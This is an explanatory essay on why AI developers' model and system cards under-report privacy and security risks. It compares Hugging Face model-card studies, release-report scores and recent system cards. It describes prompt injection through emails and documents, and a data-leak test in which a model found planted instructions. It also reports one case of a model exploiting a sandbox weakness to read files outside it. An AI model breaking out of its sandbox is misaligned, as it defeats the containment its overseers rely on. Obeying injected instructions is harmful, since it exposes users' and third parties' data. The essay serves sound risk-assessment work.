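# Privacy and security blind spots in AI developers' risk assessments, and what cybersecurity practice can teach

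## What a risk assessment covers, and what privacy and security mean for a language model

People who release artificial intelligence models often publish a document describing what the model is for, how they tested it and what could go wrong with it. The last part is a risk assessment, though it may be only a line or two long. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 460,000 of these documents and concluded that developers have "a distinct blind spot for privacy and security risks". A blind spot is a real risk that the assessor could have found but the assessment omits. It does not include risks that the assessor left out on purpose or covered in another document. Judging whether developers have such a blind spot requires terms that engineers, security specialists and AI researchers do not all use in the same way.

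### Language models and the documents published with them

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes what is likely to come next, repeating that step to produce a whole answer. The computation uses a set of numbers, often billions of them, called the model's weights. During training, software feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, called the training data, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) points out that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

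Fine-tuning adapts a general model to a particular job by training it further, for a much shorter time, on a smaller collection of text. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model. These are called open-weight models.

Developers usually document a model with a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record with nine sections, including intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations. They were mainly worried about uneven performance. Commercial face recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and the developers' documentation gave buyers little warning, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for test results broken down by age, race, sex and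 similar factors. None of the nine headings is security, and the proposal lists the privacy methods used in training as an optional detail. Privacy and security risks would most naturally go under ethical considerations. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarises that section as a discussion of any sensitive data in the model, the risks foreseen and the steps taken against them.

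Large AI companies more often publish system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines these as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risk profile, but notes that the distinction between system cards and model cards is blurred in practice. A system is the model plus everything around it, such as the standing instructions, the filters on its output and the tools it can use. The same model can therefore present different risks depending on what the developer has built around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

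System cards have also grown far beyond two pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic card from June 2026, puts that card's length at 319 pages. The card's topics include child safety, the model's behaviour in alignment tests and its resistance to prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. Anthropic reported in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside firm's prompt-injection benchmark. Developers can also add to a card after release. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its card for the model GPT-6 Astra to cover "dots", always-on agents that it had built on the model.

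### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk

Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to harm health, life, property or the environment, and a risk as that hazard weighed by its probability and severity. In one example, a language model's output encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Those ratings put it in cell 2C of a grid that Khlaaf takes from a US military safety standard. Assessors place every hazard on the grid, deal with the worst ones first, then score the hazards again to see whether the remedies worked.

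The word "vulnerability" comes from security. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. The weakness may be in a program, an office procedure or a contract with a supplier. Definitions of "threat" vary. Khlaaf uses the word only for security, to mean an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability (explained below). NIST's definition is broader and includes human error, hardware failures and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks.

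Under NIST's guide, an assessor estimates the chance that someone will attempt an attack, then the chance that an attempt will do damage, and combines the two into an overall likelihood. The guide does not prescribe a formula for this. It warns that any assessment is valid only for a limited time, because systems, their environments and attackers all change.

A risk assessment is a systematic account of the harm a system could do or suffer, and of how likely and severe that harm is. A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do. Khlaaf regards these as tools from two professions with different aims, but accepts that a safety assessment can contain a threat model. NIST distinguishes them less sharply. In its glossary, it calls threat modeling "a form of risk assessment" and includes the analysis of threats and vulnerabilities in its entry for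 risk assessment.

The classification matters little as long as an assessor does both jobs. An assessor who lists possible attacks without estimating their likelihood won't know what to fix first, and one who skips the threat model will easily miss harms that happen only because somebody wants to cause them.

### Safety, security and privacy

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming the people, property and nature around it, while security means protecting the system from surroundings that are often hostile. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has a safety problem. It has a security problem when a stranger copies its private data or tampers with its weights, and the tampering may also cause a safety problem if it leads to wrong doses.

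What security protects, by long convention, is three properties.

- **Confidentiality** means that secrets stay secret. A language model can breach it by reproducing its training data, for instance when somebody types the opening of a private letter and the model supplies the rest.
- **Integrity** means that nobody has tampered with the data or the behaviour of the system. An attacker who plants crafted text in the training data can change how the finished model answers, a technique known as data poisoning.
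- **Availability** means that the service keeps working. An attacker can send a model so many long requests that the machines running it have no capacity left for anyone else.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define security through the same three properties but distinguish it from safety by intent, so that security deals with deliberate attacks and safety with accidents and unintended behaviour. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to detect accidental corruption. A checksum is useless against an attacker who alters the message, because the attacker can compute a new one. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

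The two tests often agree, but not always. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot, working exactly as designed, to write scam letters. The system is causing harm to the outside world, so this is a safety matter by Khlaaf's test. Lin and colleagues would call it a security matter because the misuse is deliberate. Accidents can produce the reverse disagreement. NIST's guide gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be caused by a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Sorting by intent would put the first two causes under security and the rest under safety. Khlaaf's definition of security covers harmful "conditions" as well as adversaries, so even a power failure can count as a security matter.

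Direction of harm seems the more practical test for deciding what an assessment should contain, since an assessor can apply it without guessing at anyone's motives. Intent matters later, when someone chooses a defence, because a safeguard that works well against accidents may do nothing against an attacker, as the checksum example shows.

Privacy doesn't fit neatly under either security or safety. It overlaps with security when a loss of confidentiality exposes someone's personal details, and *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes the protection of personal privacy in its definition of confidentiality. But people can also lose privacy when nobody has broken into anything. In a draft update of its Privacy Framework, NIST (2025) gives the example of "smart" electricity meters, which record household consumption in fine detail. The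 meters worked as intended, but their readings could still give insight into what people did at home, and residents could feel watched. In Khlaaf's terms, the harm comes from the system and falls on the people around it, as in any other safety problem.

Privacy specialists therefore have their own goals, which NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* lists as predictability, manageability and disassociability. Roughly, people should be able to foresee what will happen to their data, an organisation should be able to correct, delete or selectively disclose it, and a system should tie data to a named person only when its work requires that.

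AI produces both sorts of privacy problem. The draft framework mentions developers who train systems on data collected without consent and systems that estimate someone's personal attributes, neither of which involves an intruder. It also mentions attacks such as membership inference, in which an outsider works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Good security would help against these attacks, but it would not address the lack of consent.

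Lin and colleagues list patient privacy under security in their healthcare examples, but their definition of security requires an adversary. Under that definition, if a model revealed one patient's details in response to another patient's innocent question, it would count as a safety failure. If an organisation leaves privacy entirely to its security team, nobody may be responsible for such cases.

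### Three groups called developers

The word "developer" covers people in different positions. Some upload models to public repositories such as Hugging Face, which is among the largest. These uploaders include hobbyists, academics and companies, and many of their models are fine-tuned copies of other people's models. Rao and colleagues took all their model cards from Hugging Face, and they note that this leaves out risks that developers describe on other platforms or in internal company records. Their conclusion about developers therefore applies mainly to those who upload models to Hugging Face.

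Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the most capable models, employ specialists to test them, and publish the long system cards described above. They also run many of their models as services, so they can add a filter or change a standing instruction after release. An uploader cannot make these changes to copies that other people have already downloaded.

Other firms build applications on models they did not train. Mitchell and colleagues distinguished software developers who work on products from people who develop models, and expected the product developers to read model cards when making design decisions. An application builder may never publish a card, but it decides which data the model can access and what the model can do with that data.

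This division of knowledge makes it hard for any one party to write a complete assessment. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, since there are too many possible uses to assess together. Similarly, a self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in city streets. An uploader can report what went into a model and how it performed in tests, but only the application builder knows how it will be used.

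### A clinic's email assistant

A hypothetical clinic wants help with its email. It downloads an open-weight model from a public repository and fine-tunes it on several years of its own letters to patients and specialists, so that the replies sound like the clinic's. The letters contain names, dates of birth, diagnoses and prescriptions. The model runs on a server in the building. It can open every message in the clinic's shared inbox, search older correspondence and send replies from the clinic's address, but it cannot access the medical records system. Staff do not read the replies before they go out. Anyone who knows the email address can write to it, including patients, relatives, pharmacies, salespeople and strangers with bad intentions.

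One hazard is a reply that contains another patient's diagnosis. This could happen without an attacker, if an ordinary question about a medicine led the model to reproduce a passage from someone else's letter. It could also happen if a stranger emailed instructions to send copies of old correspondence. The vulnerability in that case is that the model receives both the clinic's instructions and the stranger's message as text, and may follow the wrong one. Published addresses attract hostile mail all the time, so the likelihood that someone will eventually try this is high. The risk estimate depends mostly on how often an attempt would succeed and how much the assistant could then send out.

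Patients have a privacy complaint even if no letter ever leaks, because they gave the clinic their details for treatment and the clinic used those details to train a language model. A security review could find every password strong and every program up to date and still not address that complaint.

The card that came with the downloaded model could include hardly any of this, because the uploader knew nothing about the inbox or the letters. The clinic knows only what the uploader chose to disclose about the model's original training data, but still has to assess the finished assistant. To improve such assessments, Rao and colleagues recommend that developers learn from established cybersecurity and privacy practice. This means treating AI systems as software that attackers can compromise, sharing security information, and adopting security-first and privacy-first approaches, which make both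 concerns a requirement from the first design decision.

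## What developers report, compared with researchers' concerns and recorded harms

Rao and colleagues base that advice on a comparison of the risks that developers mention in model cards, the risks that researchers describe in academic and industry frameworks, and the harms that AI systems have caused. Privacy and security account for 3% of developers' risk mentions, 12% of researchers' and 8% of the recorded harms. The 3% is the main evidence for a blind spot, so it matters how Rao and colleagues arrived at it and whether it holds for developers who publish elsewhere.

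### How 461,181 model cards became a catalogue of risks

A snapshot of Hugging Face that Rao and colleagues took in July 2024 contained 765,973 model repositories, of which 461,181 (60%) had a model card. They used a program to search the cards for sections on risk, with terms such as "limitations", "bias", "misuse" and "safety", and found such sections in 64,116 cards (14%).

About 85% of those sections gave no substantive information, and in 52,983 cards the developer had not replaced the default template's request for details about risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the snapshot, had a risk section that the researchers could analyse. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates. Where several cards shared a text, Rao and colleagues kept only the most downloaded card, which left 2,672 cards.

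OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then extracted each risk from these sections as a short phrase with a verb and an object. The phrases ranged from specific warnings, such as one about texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), to vague ones such as "makes mistakes". On a test sample of 50 cards, GPT-4o's output matched that of human annotators 90% of the time. Software removed most of the near-duplicates and two of the researchers removed the rest by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks.

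GPT-4o also sorted the risks into seven categories. It classified each risk three times, and Rao and colleagues kept a category only if it came up at least twice. Its choices matched human judgement on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. The researchers also tested the method on risks that other people had already classified by hand, and it was right 83% of the time. They then reviewed their whole catalogue and found that GPT-4o had misclassified less than 1% of it.

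The samples of 50 are too small to show how well GPT-4o recognises privacy and security risks. If such risks make up 3% of the total, a random sample of 50 would contain one or two. The review of the whole catalogue is more reassuring, although reviewers may be inclined to accept existing labels.

Giving each risk a single category also hides some mentions of privacy. Rao and colleagues quote a risk from the research literature that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and "privacy leakage". GPT-4o filed this under misinformation and the human coders filed it under discrimination, so neither counted it as a privacy risk. The privacy category is also too broad, because it includes the unauthorised sharing of copyrighted material alongside memorised training data and vulnerabilities in code.

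### The three collections side by side

The researchers' concerns came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had gathered 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The recorded harms came from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. Its contributors submit news reports of AI systems causing harm, and volunteer editors group them by incident. For the risks developers reported, Rao and colleagues used all 37,401 risk mentions in the cards, including duplicates. They reasoned that the other two collections also contain repeats, since several frameworks can list the same risk.

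The five categories below are those for which Rao and colleagues give a figure from every collection.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

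Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of their mentions) and limits or failures of the model itself (37%). Those two categories also account for about half of the recorded harms, so developers had good reason to mention them.

Rao and colleagues state that some risks appear "over ten times" more often in research than in model cards, but that ratio covers privacy and security together with overreliance and socioeconomic harm. For privacy and security alone, the figures are 12% in research and 3% in model cards, a ratio of four. The corresponding ratio of recorded harms to model cards is a little under three.

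Privacy and security also look different when counted separately. Of the risks researchers described, 6% were about leaks of sensitive information and 6% were about vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them. Among the recorded harms, leaks made up 7% (roughly 60 incidents) and attacks 1% (roughly 9). On this evidence, developers' silence about privacy is easier to fault than their silence about attacks, at least if the news covers both fairly.

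The result would change considerably under a broader definition of security. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security matter, which would combine the malicious-use row with the first row. The combined share would be 7% for developers, 29% for researchers and 30% for recorded harms. Most of the added incidents involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, where the AI system usually does what its user wants and the victim is someone else.

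### Problems with comparing shares

A subject's share can be low because developers neglect it or because they write a great deal about other subjects. If a model card described memorisation once and bias in nine different ways, privacy's share would be only 10%, even though the developer had not overlooked it. Discrimination and model failures dominate model cards. When both are excluded, privacy and security make up about 16% of developers' remaining mentions, about 16% of the remaining harms, and 20% of researchers' remaining risks. Much of the gap in the main result therefore comes from how heavily developers concentrate on bias and performance.

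The absolute numbers are harder to excuse. About 1,100 of the 37,401 mentions (3%) concern privacy or security. Even if each came from a different card, only about one in nine cards with substantive risk information would mention either topic, or about one in 400 of all cards in the snapshot. The second figure mostly reflects blank risk sections, and developers who leave the section blank have ignored bias just as much as privacy.

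The search may also have missed some relevant text, because the terms Rao and colleagues list for finding risk sections include neither "privacy" nor "security". Their count could have left out a card that dealt with personal data under its own heading and had no general section on risks. Nobody has reported how many such cards there are, but running the search again with the two words added would be a fairly easy way to check.

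Copied text is a problem mainly because it can cause one developer's concerns to be counted many times. If the makers of a popular model write a paragraph about bias, and a thousand people upload fine-tuned versions with the paragraph attached, the count can include a thousand mentions of one team's concern. The confidence intervals that Rao and colleagues calculate don't correct for this, because the method treats the mentions as independent. Copying probably doesn't explain the low figure for privacy and security, though, because the figure is also 3% in the catalogue, from which Rao and colleagues had removed duplicates. The shares for discrimination and model failures also match in both places, which is a little surprising given that duplicates were removed from only one.

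The researchers' 12% is an awkward standard for judging anyone else. People who write a framework of AI risks try to cover every kind of risk, including remote ones, and may split one kind into several entries, whereas someone writing a model card describes a particular model. An uploader whose model identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves may have no personal data to worry about, and would be right to write more about the plants the model gets wrong.

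Recorded harms are a better standard in principle, but the incident database has gaps. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect bias in media coverage. Car crashes and offensive images attract reporters, but someone who sees a model reproduce a line from a real medical letter may not realise it is real, and an attacker who has copied a company's data has good reason to keep quiet. This would make the figures for leaks and attacks too low, particularly the 1% for attacks. The database also covers all kinds of AI, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, whereas 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models.

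Reporting of privacy and security risks shows some sign of improvement. These risks made up 3% of the catalogue in 2024, six times their share in a version that Rao and colleagues built from cards up to October 2022. However, the earlier share was only two or three of 474 unique risk mentions, or about 0.5%. Rao and colleagues attribute the rise to the spread of models that handle images, sound or video as well as text. Models with inputs other than text account for 9% of all the catalogued risks but 20% of those about privacy and security. For models that read only text, the privacy and security share is therefore slightly below the overall 3%.

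### Release reports from larger developers

Hugging Face poorly represents the companies whose models most people use. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 releases of general-purpose models, including those from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For each release, they gathered everything the developer had published at launch, such as technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases, and assessed it as one report. They searched for these materials between July and October 2025.

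Volunteers with a background in AI research scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including privacy and data protection. A report that gave no evaluation scored 0, and a vague statement such as "We check for X" scored 1. A concrete result without much explanation of the method scored 2. To score 3, a report had to describe the test well enough for readers to understand or repeat it. For example, a developer who wrote that a model might reproduce personal data would score 1. Publishing the percentage of training passages that the model reproduced would raise the score to 2, and explaining how the developer chose the passages and prompted the model would raise it to 3.

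Of the 186 reports, 154 (83%) scored 0 on privacy. That is a higher proportion than for any other topic except the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Half the reports scored 0 on sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violent threats.

| Developer | Releases | Privacy | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
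| Meta | 8 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each report received a whole-number score, so the totals can be recovered from these averages. Anthropic's average of 0.11 across nine releases comes from a single point, given for one vague mention in one report. OpenAI's 17 releases scored eight points in total, and Google's 15 scored 19. Google clearly reported more than the others, but its average is still closer to the score for a vague mention than to the score for a concrete result.

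The scores show no steady trend. The average privacy score stayed between 0.26 and 0.40 in each quarter from the start of 2024 to March 2025. It fell to zero for the 22 models released in the next quarter, then rose to 0.64 for the 11 models in the quarter after that. Those 11 models scored seven points in total, which could have come from just three reports. Reuel and colleagues do find a decline in reporting on bias and environmental costs.

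Two people independently scored a sample of 20 releases on all seven topics. Their agreement was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high enough to trust the large number of zeros. Small differences between companies are less reliable, because one annotator's decision to give a 1 instead of a 0 can double an average.

The scores also omit most of the security information this comparison needs, because none of the seven topics is security. A developer could publish an excellent study of prompt injection and still score zero on everything. On privacy, the scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was, so a weak test described in full would earn a 3. Describing a precaution, such as removing names from training data, does not count as reporting an evaluation, so a developer that builds its systems with serious attention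 to privacy could also score badly.

Outside researchers supply some of the missing tests. Across all topics, third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. This comparison favors outside researchers, because anyone who publishes a study of data leaks has necessarily evaluated them, while a company's report receives a zero for each topic it omits. Outside researchers have also concentrated on subjects other than privacy, which has 162 third-party entries in the dataset, compared with 1,388 for sensitive content.

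The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, also found uneven reporting. Its 100 indicators cover the whole process of building and supplying a model. But Reuel and colleagues point out that the 2024 edition covered 14 models and assessed risk evaluation in broad terms, such as whether a developer had demonstrated its model's risks. A developer's total score on such an index can change even when its privacy disclosures stay the same.

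### Tests in recent system cards

System cards published since those searches are much more informative about prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports separate results for direct attacks, where a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, where a document or web page contains the malicious instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

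An outside firm, Gray Swan, ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that at least one attack in 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of tests use different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but repetition also raises the success rate, because a small chance of success on each attempt adds up when an attacker can keep trying. The 15-attempt figure is more relevant to a clinic with a public email address, since a stranger can send 15 emails in an afternoon.

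OpenAI also tested whether the model would disclose data while doing office work with email, messaging and other applications. In these tests, which OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, the model sent data where it shouldn't in 4.3% of cases. The rate was no better (4.5%) when the model was given the company's policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, although the same policy had reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. In another test, the model found a message board with planted instructions, some of which encouraged it to reveal private information. It engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52%.

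These results concern information that the model comes across while working. Memorised training data is a separate problem, because that information is already in the weights. OpenAI writes that it filtered the training data, partly to reduce personal information, but gives no figure for how much of it remained.

Anthropic likewise gives prompt injection its own section in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The section is about nine pages long and covers coding, operating a computer and browsing the web, with a separate part on attacks by outside testers. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. It also discloses that during outside testing the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

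Privacy is much less visible in that card. None of the well over a hundred headings in its table of contents mentions privacy, personal data or memorisation, though a test could still appear under another heading. In its account of the training data, Anthropic says that it removed duplicates and that its web crawler does not access password-protected pages. Both are relevant to privacy, but neither is a measurement of what the finished model can reveal.

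Anthropic released a newer pair of models in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through their card section by section, and prompt injection again has its own section. Anthropic's announcement page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists "Data privacy" separately from "Safety and alignment". A reader looking for everything Anthropic says about privacy would need to consult more than the card.

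Google's policy is to divide its reporting among several documents. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as a source of "essential information" and says that a detailed technical report will be published once for each family of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November, says that it includes more information than earlier cards, particularly about training data and intended uses. Model cards are short by design, so comparing one with a 200-page system card from Anthropic would show more about the two companies' publishing habits than about their testing.

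The long cards also say a good deal about the risks that models pose to other people's computers, which is a separate subject from the security of the models themselves. OpenAI's card classifies GPT-6 Astra as having a "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Anthropic's card has a chapter of some 14 pages on similar abilities and the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also says it protects the model itself by encrypting stored copies of the weights and restricting access to them. Anyone counting a card's mentions of security would need to separate the two subjects, or a model that is dangerous to others would appear to have had a thorough assessment of its own security.

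### Whether silence means that nobody looked

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a missing document can mislead readers about whether a developer tested its model. In April 2025 the model was available without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had carried out "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations during development and further evaluations for assurance, and that documentation was coming. When Google published a six-page card, an expert on AI governance called its information on safety testing "meager", according to a later Fortune report. Google replied that a fuller technical report would follow, and the report it eventually published discusses safety evaluations.

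In the first week of April, Google had not yet released the documents, so anyone scoring them would have found no results. This did not mean that Google had tested nothing, but outsiders could not tell whether any tests covered privacy. The spokesperson's statement, as Fortune quoted it, did not specify what the evaluations measured.

Reuel and colleagues reduce this problem by combining all the launch documents and using the latest version of each, but they cannot remove it, because companies also keep internal records. Under their scoring rules, a report that openly stated that the developer had not evaluated a topic would have scored 0, the same as a report that never mentioned the topic. The researchers found no such statement. When a report does not mention privacy tests, readers therefore cannot tell whether the developer ran none or ran one and kept the result to itself.

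Not every omission is a blind spot, and Rao and colleagues did not set out to determine which omissions in individual cards were. The leaf classifier raises few privacy issues to disclose, and an uploader who refers readers to the original model's card may have covered the risk that way. Companies can also leave out risks deliberately, and some of the developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed described such omissions on other topics.

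The case is strongest for people who fine-tune language models on text about real people and then upload them. They know what the text contained, or could check, and it has been widely known for years that models can repeat their training text. If the clinic published its fine-tuned model with the default template still in the risk section, an innocent explanation would be hard to find. The risk from prompt injection is harder to judge at upload. If a model only labels text, a malicious instruction may cause nothing worse than a wrong label, but the same weakness is serious in an assistant that can send email. The uploader could still warn that the model has not been tested against such instructions.

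OpenAI and Anthropic test for prompt injection, pay attention to outside results and publish failures, so a general charge of blindness to security no longer fits the largest laboratories. The charge is better supported for memorised personal data, where Reuel and colleagues found mostly zeros in public reports up to late 2025, but those zeros are weak evidence about companies with large internal testing programmes. Less is known about firms that build applications on other people's models. Reuel and colleagues excluded models fine-tuned for particular uses, and Rao and colleagues' count would not include a business that never uploads its model to Hugging Face.

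If a model card has no results for memorisation or prompt injection, the clinic has to choose a model without knowing why the results are missing. It can ask the uploader whether anyone ran the tests, or run them itself. It would need to test again after fine-tuning in any case.

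## Why developers leave these risks out

Rao and colleagues call the neglect of privacy and security "especially puzzling", because both depend directly on a model's design and training data. Developers know these better than anyone else. The simplest explanation would be ignorance, and older studies supported it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In 2023 Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and concluded that many had little exposure to attacks on machine learning.

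Ignorance explains less of this omission today, at least among professionals. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024. Many already knew that models can memorise passages from their training data, and they repeated well-known examples from research. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who were building agents, which are AI products that use tools and carry out tasks for a user. Fourteen of them raised the risk that an agent would leak personal information or intellectual property.

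Thirteen of the 25 Europeans had doctorates, and everyone in the IBM study had already worked on reducing risks, so these developers are not typical uploaders. A hobbyist on Hugging Face may know much less. But if well-informed developers also leave privacy and security out of their documents, there must be reasons other than ignorance. Six seem plausible, and they call for different remedies.

### Privacy is hard to measure

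A developer can test for toxic output by running a standard set of prompts and reporting the score. To test for memorised personal data, the developer has to choose passages from the training data and decide how to prompt for them and how close a match counts as a leak. A low score may only mean that the prompts were poor.

Reuel and colleagues scored release reports and also held ten interviews in September 2025 with people from for-profit and non-profit model developers. They attribute the sparse reporting on privacy to a lack of reliable methods. One interviewee described designing new evaluation frameworks as "incredibly time consuming", and another said there weren't enough research staff to do the work. In the European study, 11 of the 25 developers asked for better tools, and many said they lacked ways to detect privacy risks or check whether a safeguard worked. *Expanding ML-Documentation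 Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes a similar problem in security, where even practitioners who know about attacks struggle to evaluate their own models.

Developers don't always give a risk lower priority because it is difficult to address, however. Lee and colleagues asked each IBM developer to rank five risks to their product. One gave high priority to leaks of proprietary data because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. In both studies, some developers ranked a risk lower because they believed a solution already existed. That is a poor reason unless somebody is using the solution, and Klymenko and colleagues found little adoption of anything beyond basic measures such as anonymising data.

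Environmental costs make a useful comparison because developers have shown that they can report them. On the 0-to-3 scale that Reuel and colleagues used, environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. The obstacles to estimating emissions, such as computing providers that refuse to say where their data centres are, can't easily explain such a fall. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad.

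Developers can therefore stop reporting something even when they know how to measure it. Releasing an inexpensive, trusted test for memorisation would show how much the lack of one limits reporting on privacy. If this is the main obstacle, results should start to appear in model cards soon after the test's release, even if the law and customer demand don't change.

### The cost of a leak falls on other people

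Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that many systems are insecure because the people who could protect them do not bear the financial losses when those systems fail. One of his examples was cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks.

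Anderson added that in markets where the first successful product tends to keep its lead, a company does better to release early and fix security later. Anderson also argued that buyers who can't tell a secure product from an insecure one won't pay extra for security, so a seller who invests in it gets nothing back.

The uploader of the clinic's model is in much the same position as the British banks. If the email assistant reveals a diagnosis, the patient suffers and the clinic is held responsible, but the uploader may never hear about it. The clinic chose the model without the patient having a say, and it could not use the cards to compare how much different models leak.

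Interviews with developers fit this account well. One told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies focus on toxic output because their risk managers already treat it as a threat to reputation. Developers at IBM explained their rankings by the effect on the agent's performance (14 of 35), on whether people would use it (13) and on regulatory compliance (11). Lee and colleagues conclude that risks to the product and the business came before end users' privacy.

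Developers ranked privacy higher when a paying client cared about it. One IBM developer prioritized the risk of exposing personal data to outside tools because clients worried about details such as ID numbers. Safeguards also had drawbacks that the team could see immediately. Twenty-two developers mentioned the extra engineering work, and 12 said restrictions could make an agent less useful.

The same economic incentives could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed results on prompt injection and very little on memorisation. A hijacked agent harms the paying customer, whereas memorised text mostly concerns other people whose words were in the training data. Another possible explanation is that prompt injection is easier to measure, since it is usually clear whether an injected instruction worked. A change in liability would distinguish between the two explanations. If developers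 had to compensate people whose data their models leaked, and testing increased before a better test was invented, incentives would have been the main reason they had published so little.

Regulation also changes incentives, but companies may test only what the regulator checks. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. One, an outside expert, worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot produce them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant, because regulators would go after the worst. Most of the interviews concerned harmful content, so they are better evidence of how companies respond to rules than of how they treat personal data.

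### Published results can end up in court

A developer that finds memorised text in its own model has a reason to keep quiet, because the finding could help someone sue. It would show that the model contains the text, and perhaps also that the developer knew this when it released the model.

Plaintiffs have already used memorisation as evidence in copyright cases. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint included long passages from its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society, and held that memorising song lyrics in a model counts as copying them. In both cases the plaintiffs got the text by prompting the models. Developers therefore gain only limited protection by not publishing memorisation tests, since anyone with access to a model can look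 for memorised text, although plaintiffs then have to do that work.

Reuel and colleagues found that developers report least where bad results could cause trouble with regulators or damage their reputation. They suggest "safe harbors", rules that would protect developers who report problems in good faith. However, one interviewee named compliance and reducing risk as reasons for running evaluations. Fear of the law can thus lead a company to run tests without publishing the results.

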